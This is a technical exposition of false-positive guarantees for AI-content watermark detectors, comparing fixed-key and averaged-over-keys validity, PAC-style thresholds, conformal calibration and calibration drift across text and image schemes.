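OpenAI announced its text watermark on October 5, 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* and described the method in a technical report, *textGrain: Entropy-calibrated watermarking for language model text*. Under Gumbel-max sampling, the key fully determines each word choice, whereas textGrain leaves some of the choice to chance. Xiang Li, the report's first author, gave an example in Fan Xiaoli's (2026) *China Science Daily* article, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. If a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold", half of the keys might raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over keys is still 50%, but any one key skews the choice detectably.

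Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out how each token is chosen:

1. The key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into $B$ blocks and fill a table of $B$ rows and $m$ columns with random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a long right tail.
2. One column is selected at random, in a way the detector can reproduce.
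3. An optimization adjusts the probabilities of the blocks to favor those with high entries in the table, within a budget: the key may use up at most a set fraction of the model's entropy at that step.
4. The system draws a block from the adjusted probabilities, and then a token within that block according to the model's own probabilities.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the blocks, the table and the column for each position and reads the entry for the token that appears there. It converts that entry into $Y$, the share of the Gumbel distribution below it. On unmarked text $Y$ is uniform, so the sum of $-\log(1-Y)$ over $n$ tokens has the same Gamma($n$, 1) distribution as a Gumbel-max sum. The entropy budget affects how high marked text scores, but not the distribution for unmarked text.

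Repetition requires more care here than with green lists. Two different tokens that follow the same context may fall into the same block, and the detector then gives both the same value of $Y$. Dropping repeated pairs of context and token would not remove these repeated values, since the pairs are different. According to Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, OpenAI's implementation scores only the first occurrence of each context. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's theorems assume fresh random values at every scored position, and they leave open how to extend the theorems to the repeated contexts of OpenAI's implementation.

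OpenAI gives access to its detector only to approved researchers and institutions, according to Fan, so Dao and colleagues rebuilt it from the technical report. At a target of 1%, their version had a false positive rate of at most 1.00% on every dataset, averaged over 1,000 keys. This supports the Gamma calculation but does not test the detector that OpenAI runs.

### When the assumptions fail

The software computes the watermark's random numbers from the key with a pseudorandom function, and the proofs treat the function's output as truly random. This is safe for a sound cryptographic function. If some fixed text had a noticeably higher false positive rate under the function than under true randomness, anyone could tell the function's output from random numbers by scoring that text, which such a function is supposed to prevent. A simple non-cryptographic hash offers no such assurance. For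 example, if it gives many contexts the same seed, those contexts act like repeats even though they look different, and removing duplicates will not catch them.

For images, a random string keeps the binomial calculation correct on average even if the extractor is biased. With a fixed string, a small bias in the extracted bits has a large effect on the false positive rate. If each of 48 bits independently matches the provider's string 55% of the time on unmarked pictures, instead of 50%, the chance of at least 41 matches rises from 0.3 to 7.7 in a million, well above the target of one in a million.

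Dao and colleagues report that Stable Signature's developers found a bias of this kind in their extractor. The developers corrected it by whitening, a transformation that centers the extractor's outputs and removes the correlations between them on a set of natural images. The correction depends on that set, so a detector that needs it no longer has a guarantee from the key alone. Other kinds of images may still produce biased bits.

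TANGO, a watermark by Arabi and colleagues, checks pairs of token colors against a fixed rule. It colors the vocabulary only once per key, so "the" has the same color in every pair that contains it. The number of matches is binomial only if the second token's color is uniform and independent of the first's, and if matches at different positions are independent. Arabi and colleagues state that real text meets neither condition exactly, because neighboring words are correlated.

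They measured the effect on ordinary text under their default key. The average $z$ should be 0. For adjacent tokens it ranged from −0.93 to +0.98, depending on the target value in the rule. The default is to use tokens two places apart for this reason, and the average then ranged from −0.42 to +0.24. If the distribution otherwise keeps its normal shape, an average of +0.98 lowers the effective threshold from 4 to 3.02, and the false positive rate rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 1.3 in 1,000. An average of +0.24 raises it to 8 or 9 in 100,000. If the match rate is off by a constant amount, the shift in $z$ grows with the square root of the text's length.

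The choice of coloring matters even more. Arabi and colleagues also tried giving tokens with similar meanings the same color, so that swapping in a synonym would leave the watermark intact. Related words tend to occur near each other, so unmarked text satisfied the rule far too often. The detector flagged 60% of unmarked texts with two colors and 30.5% with three. Their final design cuts a sorted list of tokens into equal groups, which keeps the false positive rate close to its nominal value. They set each model's threshold using unmarked text.

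Content can also depend on the key even if its author never used the key. A person who quotes a watermarked paragraph copies its signal too. *TextSeal* reports that a model trained on watermarked text inherits a detectable trace of the watermark. The model's output then depends on the key, even if the model's developer never had it, so the calculated p-value does not limit how often the detector flags that output.

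## Why the key in use can do worse than the average key

The p-values calculated so far are probabilities over freshly drawn keys. But a provider draws one key, keeps it secret and tests millions of texts with it, so that key's false positive rate is the one that matters to the people who wrote those texts.

*AutoMark* illustrates the problem with a deliberately naive scheme. The key sorts the vocabulary at random into 100 classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token falls in the first class. For any given text, one key in 100 puts the last token in that class, so the false positive rate averaged over keys is 1%. If nine texts in ten end with a full stop, then under the one key in 100 that puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags at least 90% of human-written texts. Under the other 99 it flags about 0.1% on average, which keeps the average over all keys at 1%.

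### Three kinds of validity

Imagine a table with a row for every possible key and a column for every text that someone might write without the key. A cell has a mark if the detector would flag that text under that key. Dao and colleagues define three kinds of validity, which correspond to three ways of counting the marks:

- A detector is **valid on average over keys** if marks fill at most a share α of the whole table, with each column weighted by how common its text is.
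- It is **valid for every fixed input** if marks fill at most a share α of each column.
- It is **valid for the key in use** if marks fill at most a share α of each row, with the columns weighted as before.

In symbols, let $P$ be a population of unmarked content and $p_\xi(x)$ the p-value of content $x$ under key $\xi$. The false positive rate of that key is

$$\text{FPR}_P(\xi) = \Pr_{X \sim P}[p_\xi(X) \le \alpha].$$

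| Valid | Condition | Statisticians' term |
|---|---|---|
| On average over keys | $\mathbb{E}_\xi[\text{FPR}_P(\xi)] \le \alpha$ | Marginal |
| For every fixed input | $\Pr_\xi[p_\xi(x) \le \alpha] \le \alpha$ for every $x$ | Pointwise |
| For the key in use | $\text{FPR}_P(\xi) \le \alpha$ with probability 1 over keys | Conditional |

If every column is within the limit, so is the whole table, and the same is true of rows. So validity for every fixed input implies validity on average, and so does validity for the key in use. No other implication holds among the three. For example, the last-token scheme has marks in exactly 1% of each column, but some of its rows are at least 90% full.

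The opposite failure is also possible. In the experiments in *AutoMark*, an AI agent produced a detector, ConcordMark-v0, that combined a keyed test with a classifier that had learned to recognize AI-written text without using the key. It kept false positives on human writing to about 1%, but it flagged 31% of unmarked chatbot replies. Any text that the classifier flags is flagged under every key.

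The definition from Zhao and colleagues is the column condition. An earlier paper on the limits of watermarking, *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), adopts the same condition because a random key removes the need for assumptions about human writing. This is an advantage, but it comes from averaging over keys the provider never uses.

No useful detector can keep its false positive rate within the limit for the key in use on every population. If a population consists of a single text, the false positive rate is either 0% or 100%, so the detector must never flag that text. The same argument applies to every other text, so the detector could never flag anything. A guarantee about the key in use therefore has to specify a population or allow some keys to exceed the limit.

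The average over keys would be the right measure if a provider drew a new key for every item. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* links the random-key calculation to tracing leaks, where each user gets a separate random key, and the fixed-key calculation to copy protection, which uses a single secret. A chatbot provider that marks all its output with one key is closer to the copy-protection case.

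### How many keys are bad

Dao and colleagues measured how much individual keys differ from the average in ten detectors, seven for text and three for images. Nine have a threshold derived from theory, while the tenth, SynthID's Bayesian score, needs one calibrated on sample data. For each detector, they looked separately at the 1,000 keys behind the averages reported earlier, again with a target of 1%.

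A key counts as bad on a dataset if the detector flags more than 1.5% of the items under it. A key with a true rate of 1% would rarely exceed that threshold by chance. It would flag 100 of 10,000 items on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 150 flags would be five standard deviations above the average.

The table shows how the share of bad keys varied across datasets under the theoretical threshold. The last column gives the false positive rate, averaged over all 1,000 keys, on the dataset with the largest share of bad keys.

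| Detector | Fewest bad keys | Most bad keys | Dataset with the most | Average rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 5.9% | 14.7% | Patents | 0.89% |
| TextSeal | 3.0% | 14.2% | Court opinions | 0.89% |
| Gumbel-max | 4.6% | 14.7% | Court opinions | 0.94% |
| GaussMark | 0.4% | 17.1% | Chat logs | 0.99% |
| SynthID, average score | 0.0% | 5.1% | Web pages (Nemotron-CC) | 0.98% |
| textGrain, rebuilt | 0.0% | 4.5% | Web pages (Nemotron-CC) | 1.00% |
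| Tree-Ring | 0.0% | 4.8% | Web page screenshots | 0.45% |
| Stable Signature | 8.0% | 11.9% | AI-generated images | 0.70% |
| VideoSeal | 0.1% | 4.3% | Chest X-rays | 0.72% |

GaussMark's average false positive rate never exceeded 1.00% on any dataset, yet up to 17.1% of its keys were bad. A faulty approximation cannot explain this, because GaussMark's score is exactly normal over the key for every fixed text.

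The average rate can be low even when some keys have high rates, because most keys do better than the target. On patents, 14.7% of green-list keys had rates above 1.5%. These keys contribute at least 0.22 percentage points to the average of 0.89%, so the other keys must average less than 0.79%. A developer who pools results over many keys sees only the 0.89% and concludes that the detector is slightly conservative.

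Tree-Ring hides a pattern, the key, in the random noise from which a diffusion model generates an image. The detector runs the generation process backward and compares the recovered noise with the key. In theory, its threshold is valid for the key in use if the noise recovered from an unmarked image is normally distributed. Some keys do badly on screenshots and X-rays, which suggests that the noise recovered from such images is not normally distributed.

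These percentages measure the chance of drawing a bad key. They do not show that any company is using one, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI keep their keys secret. In Dao and colleagues' rebuilt version of textGrain, some keys had more than twice the target rate on several datasets.

The problem also occurs when the target is 5% rather than 1%. With the limit for a bad key raised to 7.5%, up to 11.9% of green-list keys and 14.0% of GaussMark keys were still bad.

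### Shared phrases and a fixed key

Bad keys arise because unmarked texts have much in common. Suppose the preceding token seeds each green list. The pair "of the" appears in most English texts, and a given key makes "the" after "of" either green in all of them or red in all of them. If a key happens to make many common pairs green, nearly every text scores slightly higher, and if it makes many of them red, nearly every text scores lower. These effects cancel over many keys, but a provider has only one, so its detector keeps that key's bias.

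Counting each pair once per text does not solve this. It removes repetition within a text, whereas bad keys come from repetition across texts.

A rough calculation shows that a little repetition between texts is enough to make some keys do worse than average. Let $s$ be the average share of scored pairs that two unrelated texts have in common. Under a random key, shared pairs contribute equally to both texts' scores and all other pairs contribute independently, so the two $z$-scores have correlation $s$. The average $z$-score of unmarked text, which should be 0, therefore varies from key to key with variance $s$.

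If two texts of 1,000 scored pairs share 20 of them, $s$ is 2% and the standard deviation of this shift is $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$. A shift of about 0.18 raises a false positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. When a quarter of the vocabulary is on the green list, a shift of that size is only two or three extra green tokens per thousand. Under a normal approximation, about one key in ten has a shift at least this large. Dao and colleagues found that 9.6% of green-list keys were bad on C4, a corpus of ordinary web text.

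The same shift causes a larger relative increase at stricter targets. It would raise a rate of 1 in 100,000 to about 1.8 in 100,000, an increase of 80% instead of 50%.

The explanation extends to detectors that do not look at pairs of tokens. Dao and colleagues write most of the scores as an inner product between a vector $a(\xi)$ derived from the key and a vector $b(x)$ derived from the content. The average score on a population is then

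$$\langle a(\xi), \mu_P \rangle, \qquad \mu_P = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}[b(X)],$$

where $\mu_P$ describes what the population has in common. This product averages to zero over keys, but it is positive for any key whose vector points toward $\mu_P$. For GaussMark, $\mu_P$ is the average direction of the gradients of human-written text. For Stable Signature and VideoSeal it is the extractor bias described earlier.

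The effect can grow with text length. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) gives the example of a key that raises the expected green share of unmarked text from 0.5 to 0.505. This shifts $z$ by $0.01\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ scored tokens. A detector set for a 1% false positive rate would then have a rate of about 2.2% at 1,000 tokens and 9% at 10,000. The real increase is probably slower if the detector counts each pair once, because common pairs then make up a smaller share of the scored tokens as the text gets longer.

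The paper's remedy was to test 50 candidate keys on 100 unmarked texts each and keep the key whose p-values were closest to uniform. This should weed out very bad keys, but it is too coarse to detect the ones that Dao and colleagues count. A shift of 0.18 moves the cumulative distribution of p-values by at most about 7 percentage points, and with only 100 texts, even a perfect key would typically deviate by 8 or 9 points by chance.

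### One preceding token or four

If common pairs cause bad keys, a longer context should produce fewer bad keys. When the four preceding tokens seed each draw, two texts get the same value only where they share a run of five tokens, which is rare in ordinary prose. Dao and colleagues tested this on Gumbel-max and on a simplified green-list detector, because the original green-list detector is too slow with longer contexts. The table gives the share of 1,000 keys that were bad.

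| Dataset | Green list, 1 token | Gumbel-max, 1 token | Green list, 4 tokens | Gumbel-max, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 10.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| C4 | 11.8% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Web pages (Nemotron-CC) | 16.1% | 14.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Python code | 8.1% | 11.0% | 1.6% | 2.7% |

The average false positive rate was the same for both context lengths, so the change affected only the spread between keys. The remaining bad keys appear on the two datasets where long passages recur across documents. Many code files open with the same license header, for example, and a key that gives the header a high score raises the score of every file that contains it. Dao and colleagues tried contexts of up to ten tokens and still found some bad keys.

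This explains the lower figures for SynthID's average score and for textGrain, which both use four preceding tokens. Neither had any bad keys on C4 or Wikipedia.

Context length also affects whether the same keys are bad across datasets. With one preceding token, the correlation between a key's false positive rates on two datasets averaged about 0.34 for green lists and 0.33 for Gumbel-max. Datasets that shared more four-token sequences also shared more bad keys. With four preceding tokens, the correlation was practically zero.

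A low correlation still leaves a risk, because a textGrain key that does well on Wikipedia is no less likely than other keys to be bad on code. If a key's rates on the 11 text datasets are independent, about 11% of keys would be bad on at least one dataset, although no more than 4.5% were bad on any single one.

Longer contexts also make a watermark more fragile. Replacing one token changes the score at that position and at every later position whose context includes it. One replacement therefore affects two scores when the context is one token long and five when it is four tokens long.

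### A hundred keys without a failure

Some tests don't find bad keys. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in a flexible order. The watermark is in the meaning of passages of about 25 tokens. An encoder turns each passage into a vector, and the score measures how well these vectors align with directions derived from the key.

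One experiment tested 100 random keys on the detectors for two models, LLaDA-8B and Dream. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate averaged 0.61% for LLaDA-8B and 0.63% for Dream, and the highest rates for any key were 0.96% and 0.98%. With a target of 5%, the averages were 3.28% and 3.23%. No key exceeded the target at any level tested.

Two features of the test make this result less surprising. First, the detector gets its p-values by ranking each text's score against those of 10,000 unmarked passages of similar length under the same key, which corrects for that key's bias. Second, these passages and the held-out negatives both came from the news-like part of C4. Dao and colleagues also found almost no bad keys when they calibrated and tested on the same source, but many when they tested on other sources.

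The detector is also conservative by design. It tries 26 passage lengths, takes the smallest p-value and multiplies it by 26. Scores for neighboring lengths are likely to be similar, so this correction is larger than necessary. This probably explains why the averages are well below the target.

Finally, 100 keys are a small sample. Testing 100 keys without a failure is compatible with up to 3.6% of all keys being bad, even on news text, by the Clopper–Pearson method. The test supports the detector on similar text but provides no evidence about code, chat logs or legal documents.

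### PAC-validity: a limit on the share of bad keys

Since no detector can be valid for every key on every population, Dao and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee that needs no sample of content. They call it PAC-validity, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework from learning theory. A detector is $(\alpha', \delta)$-PAC-valid on a population $P$ if

$$\Pr_\xi[\text{FPR}_P(\xi) > \alpha'] \le \delta .$$

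At most a share δ of keys are bad, meaning that their false positive rate is above α′. Meeting an overall target α requires $\alpha' + \delta \le \alpha$. The probability of drawing a bad key, or of drawing a good key and then flagging an unmarked item, is then at most α, so the detector is also valid on average over keys.

Any detector that is valid on average can achieve this with a stricter threshold. It has to flag content only when the p-value is at most $\alpha'\delta$. The proof uses Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity cannot often be much larger than its average. At this threshold, the false positive rate averaged over keys is at most $\alpha'\delta$, so

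$$\Pr_\xi[\text{FPR}_P(\xi) > \alpha'] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\xi[\text{FPR}_P(\xi)]}{\alpha'} \le \frac{\alpha'\delta}{\alpha'} = \delta .$$

If more than a fraction $\delta$ of keys had error rates above $\alpha'$, those keys alone would push the average above $\alpha'\delta$.

With a fixed sum $\alpha' + \delta = \alpha$, the product is largest when both numbers are α/2. The threshold is then $\alpha^2/4$. For a target of 1%,

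$$0.5\% \times 0.5\% = 0.0025\%,$$

or 1 in 40,000. At least 99.5% of keys will then have a false positive rate of 0.5% or less. For a target of 0.1%, the threshold falls to 1 in 4 million.

If the detector is valid for every fixed input, the guarantee holds on every population, including kinds of writing that nobody has tested, but it holds for each population separately. The 0.5% of keys that are bad on essays may not be the 0.5% that are bad on code. A provider that wanted the guarantee on ten populations at once could allow each a tenth of the bad keys, which would lower the threshold to 0.00025%. The populations must also be chosen without regard to the key, because for any key that ever produces a false positive, one can define a population made up entirely of unmarked texts that it flags.

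#### Why the threshold cannot be looser

Markov's inequality uses only the average, so it often gives a very conservative bound. Dao and colleagues prove that no looser threshold works for every detector, even among those valid for every fixed input. Their counterexample uses the key to switch between two detectors. With probability $q$, the key selects a bad detector, whose p-values on unmarked content are uniform between 0 and $q$. Otherwise it selects a conservative one, whose p-values are uniform between $q$ and 1. For any fixed text, the p-value over random keys is uniform between 0 and 1, so the combined detector is valid.

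Suppose a provider loosens the threshold slightly, from 0.0025% to 0.003%, and the share of bad keys, $q$, is 0.55%. Under a bad key, the detector flags 0.003/0.55, or about 0.545%, of unmarked content, which exceeds the permitted 0.5%. The share of bad keys also exceeds its permitted limit.

Real detectors perform much better than this one, which no one would build. In the rough green-list model above, with two texts sharing 2% of their pairs, a threshold of about 0.18% would keep the false-positive rate at or below 0.5% for 99.5% of keys. That threshold is about 70 times more lenient than 0.0025%, but using it requires assuming how much texts have in common, and the code and web-page results show how such an assumption can fail.

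Dao and colleagues found no bad keys for any of the nine detectors at the stricter threshold, including on code and chest X-rays. They still counted a key as bad only if it exceeded 1.5%, so this result does not directly check the promised 0.5%. By Markov's inequality, at most one key in 600 should exceed 1.5% at this threshold, so finding none among 1,000 is about what we would expect from the theory.

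The theorem also depends on accurate p-values far out in the tail, so a green-list detector needs the exact binomial test here rather than the normal approximation.

### The loss of detection power

A detector with a stricter threshold misses more watermarked content. Dao and colleagues measured this drop in detection on 1,000-token texts and on images, half of them after JPEG compression. For most detectors, they generated the watermarked content with ten different keys.

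| Detector | Power, threshold 1% | Power, threshold 0.0025% |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| TextSeal | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Gumbel-max | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| GaussMark | 99.4% | 89.4% |
| SynthID, average score | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| textGrain, rebuilt | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Tree-Ring | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Stable Signature | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| VideoSeal | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The image watermarks lose almost nothing. GaussMark loses the most, with its share of missed texts rising from 0.6% to 10.6%. The table doesn't rank the text watermarks fairly, because the texts came from different models. The green-list texts came from OPT-1.3B, for example, and the SynthID texts from a Gemma model with only 270 million parameters. When Dao and colleagues generated all the texts with Llama-3.1-8B, the loss at 1,000 tokens was small for every scheme.

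The stricter threshold reduces detection more for shorter passages, because they contain less evidence. In the 200-token example, the required number of green tokens rises from 66 at the 1% threshold to 77 at the PAC threshold. The text with 75 green tokens would be flagged at 1% but not at the PAC threshold, even though its p-value is 6.2 in 100,000. For a text with 50 scored tokens, the requirement rises from 21 to 27, so more than half the tokens would have to be green.

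### *AutoMark*'s version and its price

*AutoMark* applies the same theorem with different numbers. Its criterion, "soundness given a key", requires that, on any population, at most a fraction β of keys have a false positive rate above the target α. A detector that is valid for every fixed input meets this criterion if it divides its p-values by β. *AutoMark* sets β to 5%, which multiplies every p-value by 20.

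| | Permitted rate for a good key | Permitted share of bad keys | Threshold on the original p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues, target 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| *AutoMark*, target 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |

*AutoMark*'s threshold is 20 times more lenient because the paper counts the risk of a bad key separately from the target. Under Dao and colleagues' definition, the two would add up to an overall target of 6%. A 5% chance of having drawn a bad key seems high for a provider that may use one key for years.

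Even this more lenient correction substantially reduced detection power in *AutoMark*'s tests. AI agents designed watermarks, and the evaluation measured detection power as the share of 200- to 300-token replies that each detector still caught after another model had paraphrased them. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose to submit schemes with the full factor of 20. Replacing this with the smallest factor that passed an empirical check raised the detection power of their best submissions by 13 to 15 percentage points, in one case from 70% to 83%. Across the schemes tested, detection power averaged 16.3 points lower with the provable guarantee than with the empirical correction.

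These losses are much larger than most of those in Dao and colleagues' table, despite the looser threshold. The main reason is probably that paraphrasing had already removed much of the signal from fairly short texts, so many scores were close to the threshold.

The empirical check drew 1,000 keys and tested each on 20,000 unmarked texts. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, a key counted as suspicious if it flagged at least about 1.2% of the texts. A scheme failed if it had clearly more suspicious keys than the permitted share could explain. Without any correction, 23 of the agents' 52 submissions would have failed, as did the tested versions of Gumbel-max and SynthID. TextSeal passed, although Dao and colleagues found that up to 14.2% of its keys were bad. *AutoMark*'s version used three preceding tokens instead of one, which probably explains much of the difference.

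For all but one submission, multiplying the p-values by 1.08 or less was enough to pass, and the empirical correction reduced detection power by at most 2.5 points. This suggests that most schemes need far less than a factor of 20 on the texts tested. Half of those texts were chatbot replies and half were Wikipedia articles in ten languages. The test had no separate collection of source code, where Dao and colleagues still found bad keys with four-token contexts. A factor of 1.08 could therefore be too small for a detector that also has to judge programming assignments.

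## Thresholds calibrated on unmarked content

A provider can measure and correct for the bias of its own key by running the detector with that key on a sample of unmarked content and setting the threshold from the resulting scores. The usual method is conformal calibration. Some detectors have to be calibrated on unmarked content. SynthID's Bayesian detector, for example, uses a trained score, and no known formula gives that score's distribution on unmarked text.

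### How conformal calibration works

The provider proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the key and the scoring rule. Any later change to either means starting again.
2. Collect $n$ unmarked items that played no part in choosing the key or training the detector.
3. Score each item with the key in use.
4. Score the new item and count how many calibration items score at least as high.
5. Compute the conformal p-value and flag the item if it is at most α:

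$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose a provider has 999 calibration essays, and six of them score at least as high as a new text. The p-value is 7/1,000, or 0.7%, so a detector with a 1% target flags the text. If the key happens to give common phrases high scores, the calibration essays score high too, and the new text needs a higher score to be flagged.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration items and the new item could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If the new item is unmarked and exchangeable with the others, and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. The detector flags it only if it is among the top $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, so

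$$\Pr[\hat p \le \alpha] = \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

Ties can only raise the p-value. The 1 in the numerator counts the new item itself. Without it, an item that outscored the whole sample would have a p-value of zero.

The proof assumes nothing about the score, so the threshold would control false positives even for a score that counted commas, which would be useless for detecting watermarks. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the same construction for detecting outliers of any kind. A p-value calculated from the key is valid for any content, provided the key is random. The calibrated threshold works with any key, but only if the content is a random draw from the population that supplied the sample.

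### How much a sample can support

A conformal p-value computed from $n$ calibration items cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% target needs at least 99 items. Dao and colleagues point out that PAC-validity, which limits the share of bad keys, would need about 40,000 passages for each key at its 0.0025% threshold.

A sample of 99 is enough to flag something, but not enough for a dependable error rate. The guarantee averages over calibration samples, and a provider normally collects one and keeps it. If scores have no ties, the true false positive rate of that frozen threshold follows a Beta($k$, $n+1-k$) distribution. Its variance is about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, the figure in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). For a 1% target this gives:

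| Calibration items | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.99 percentage points | 22% |
| 200 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | less than 0.01% |

*A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 calibration items for most purposes, but its example uses a 10% target, where an error of one percentage point matters much less than it would at a lower target. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) sets thresholds from 200 unmarked items and sensibly describes the results as "operating-point estimates rather than deployment guarantees".

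*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how to obtain a guarantee for the sample actually collected. It makes the p-values larger so that, with a chosen probability over the draw of the sample, the false positive rate stays within every target at once. For a single target, the binomial formula is enough. With 1,000 items, if a detector flags a text only when at most four calibration items score at least as high, instead of the usual nine, the true rate is at most 1% for about 97% of samples. Supporting a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes at least 299 items, with the threshold above all of them. A clean test run requires the same number because the calculation is the same.

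A shared calibration sample also makes the p-values of different texts dependent on each other. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new text looks more suspicious. This matters when an investigator combines the p-values of many essays to test whether any of them is marked, because Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three new items for every calibration item, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of about 20.5% in large samples.

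### When the new content differs from the sample

Dao and colleagues calibrated each of their 1,000 keys on 10,000 passages of C4 web text. On other C4 passages, the share of bad keys, those with a false positive rate above 1.5%, fell from 9.6% to 0.1% for green lists and from 10.4% to 0.2% for Gumbel-max. For images, calibration on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, removed all of Stable Signature's bad keys on held-out COCO pictures. Calibration can therefore correct the bias of an individual key as long as the content stays the same.

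The researchers then kept the thresholds and changed the content. The results for SynthID's Bayesian detector were far worse than any bad key had produced:

| Unmarked text | Average rate, target 1% | Keys above 1.5% | Average rate, target 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.40% | 0% | 3.73% |
| C4, held out | 1.12% | 0% | 5.11% |
| Patents | 1.29% | 12.6% | 8.06% |
| arXiv papers | 2.04% | 95.3% | 12.99% |
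| Chat logs | 7.65% | 100% | 29.59% |
| Enron emails | 10.69% | 100% | 26.26% |
| Europarl (parliamentary debates) | 20.41% | 100% | 54.74% |
| Court opinions | 20.76% | 100% | 31.93% |
| Python code | 34.12% | 100% | 70.01% |

The detector flagged about a third of the code files, none of which carried a watermark. It failed on code with every key, so choosing a different key would not have helped. The watermark itself did not cause the errors either, since SynthID's simpler average score uses the same kind of keyed values and flagged 0.99% of the code after the same calibration.

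Dao and colleagues do not isolate what makes the Bayesian score so sensitive, but repetition may contribute. A Bayesian score accumulates evidence both for and against a watermark, and according to Google's documentation, SynthID does not mark recently repeated sequences. If the detector also skips these sequences, a repetitive unmarked file provides less evidence against a watermark than a web article of the same length, so it gets a higher score. Testing this conjecture would require texts matched for repetition.

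### Why calibration can create bad keys

Calibrating several other detectors on the wrong content was worse than not calibrating them. For each detector, the table shows the dataset with the most bad keys after calibration, again with a 1% target.

| Detector | Dataset | Bad keys, theoretical threshold | Bad keys, calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Python code | 7.5% | 23.8% |
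| TextSeal | Europarl | 3.0% | 25.6% |
| Gumbel-max | Europarl | 4.6% | 25.9% |
| GaussMark | arXiv papers | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| SynthID, average score | Web pages (Nemotron-CC) | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| textGrain, rebuilt | Web pages (Nemotron-CC) | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Tree-Ring | Chest X-rays | 4.3% | 40.1% |
| Stable Signature | Textures | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| VideoSeal | Chest X-rays | 4.3% | 11.7% |

Calibration subtracts the key's bias on the calibration content. Suppose a key shifts the average score by $b_1$ on web text and by $b_2$ on code. After calibration on web text, the remaining shift on code is $b_2 - b_1$. If both shifts have variance $\sigma^2$ over keys and correlation $\rho$, then

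$$\operatorname{Var}(b_2 - b_1) = 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2 ,$$

which is larger than the original $\sigma^2$ whenever $\rho$ is below one half. With the correlation of about 0.34 for green lists, calibration on one dataset would increase the variance on another by about a third. SynthID's average score and textGrain have little bias to begin with, so calibration changes little.

Calibration also removes any safety margin in the theoretical threshold. Tree-Ring's threshold is conservative, with an average false positive rate of 0.29% on COCO. Calibration loosens it until the rate is about 1%. On chest X-rays, the looser threshold raises the average from 0.48% to 1.52%. That is just above the limit for a bad key, which explains much of the jump to 40.1%.

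### Drift over time

Content from the same source can also change over time. Dao and colleagues calibrated each key on one year of data and tested it on every later year. They used web text from FineWeb and photographs from Wikimedia Commons, both from 2013 to 2025, with 10,000 items per year. For green lists, TextSeal and Gumbel-max, the share of bad keys grew steadily with the gap between the years. GaussMark drifted less. SynthID's Bayesian detector deteriorated fastest, and Stable Signature showed a similar trend on photographs. SynthID's average score, textGrain, Tree-Ring and VideoSeal stayed close to the level expected from sampling noise.

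Regular recalibration would limit the drift, but recent web text is becoming harder to use because some of it now carries watermarks. If more than 1% of a calibration sample is marked with the provider's own key, the threshold for a 1% false positive target may fall among the scores of marked text. The detector could then miss most marked text, although it would not produce extra false positives. A provider can avoid the problem by calibrating on text written before its watermark existed, but that text becomes more dated over time.

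### What the experiment says about deployed detectors

These figures describe a detector that Dao and colleagues trained once on output from a small Gemma model and calibrated only on C4. They suspect that Google uses a version of the Bayesian detector, because the original SynthID-Text paper focuses on it, but cannot confirm it. A provider may well calibrate on code and legal documents too, or decline to judge them.

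Anthropic has described Claude's version of SynthID-Text without giving a threshold, calibration data or error rate. Its detector is in private preview for eligible organizations. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published nothing on false positives or false negatives. The experiment therefore shows how a detector of this design can fail, but the error rates of the detectors that Google and Anthropic operate are unknown.

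### Separate samples and an "inconclusive" verdict

One response to these failures is to calibrate separately for each kind of content. A pooled guarantee can hold even if every error falls on one group, as *A Gentle Introduction* notes, whereas calibrating within each group gives a guarantee for each. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) applies this idea to text, in a procedure motivated by the European rules on marking AI output. The procedure divides texts into cells by properties such as language, subject, length, generator version and expected amount of editing. Before calibration starts, the provider must merge cells that are too small, and it must not choose a text's cell after seeing the score.

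Each cell needs unmarked and marked texts, with records that show which is which. For a new score $s$, the detector computes two p-values:

$$p_0 = \frac{1+\#\{\text{unmarked items scoring} \ge s\}}{n_0+1}, \qquad
p_1 = \frac{1+\#\{\text{marked items scoring} \le s\}}{n_1+1}.$$

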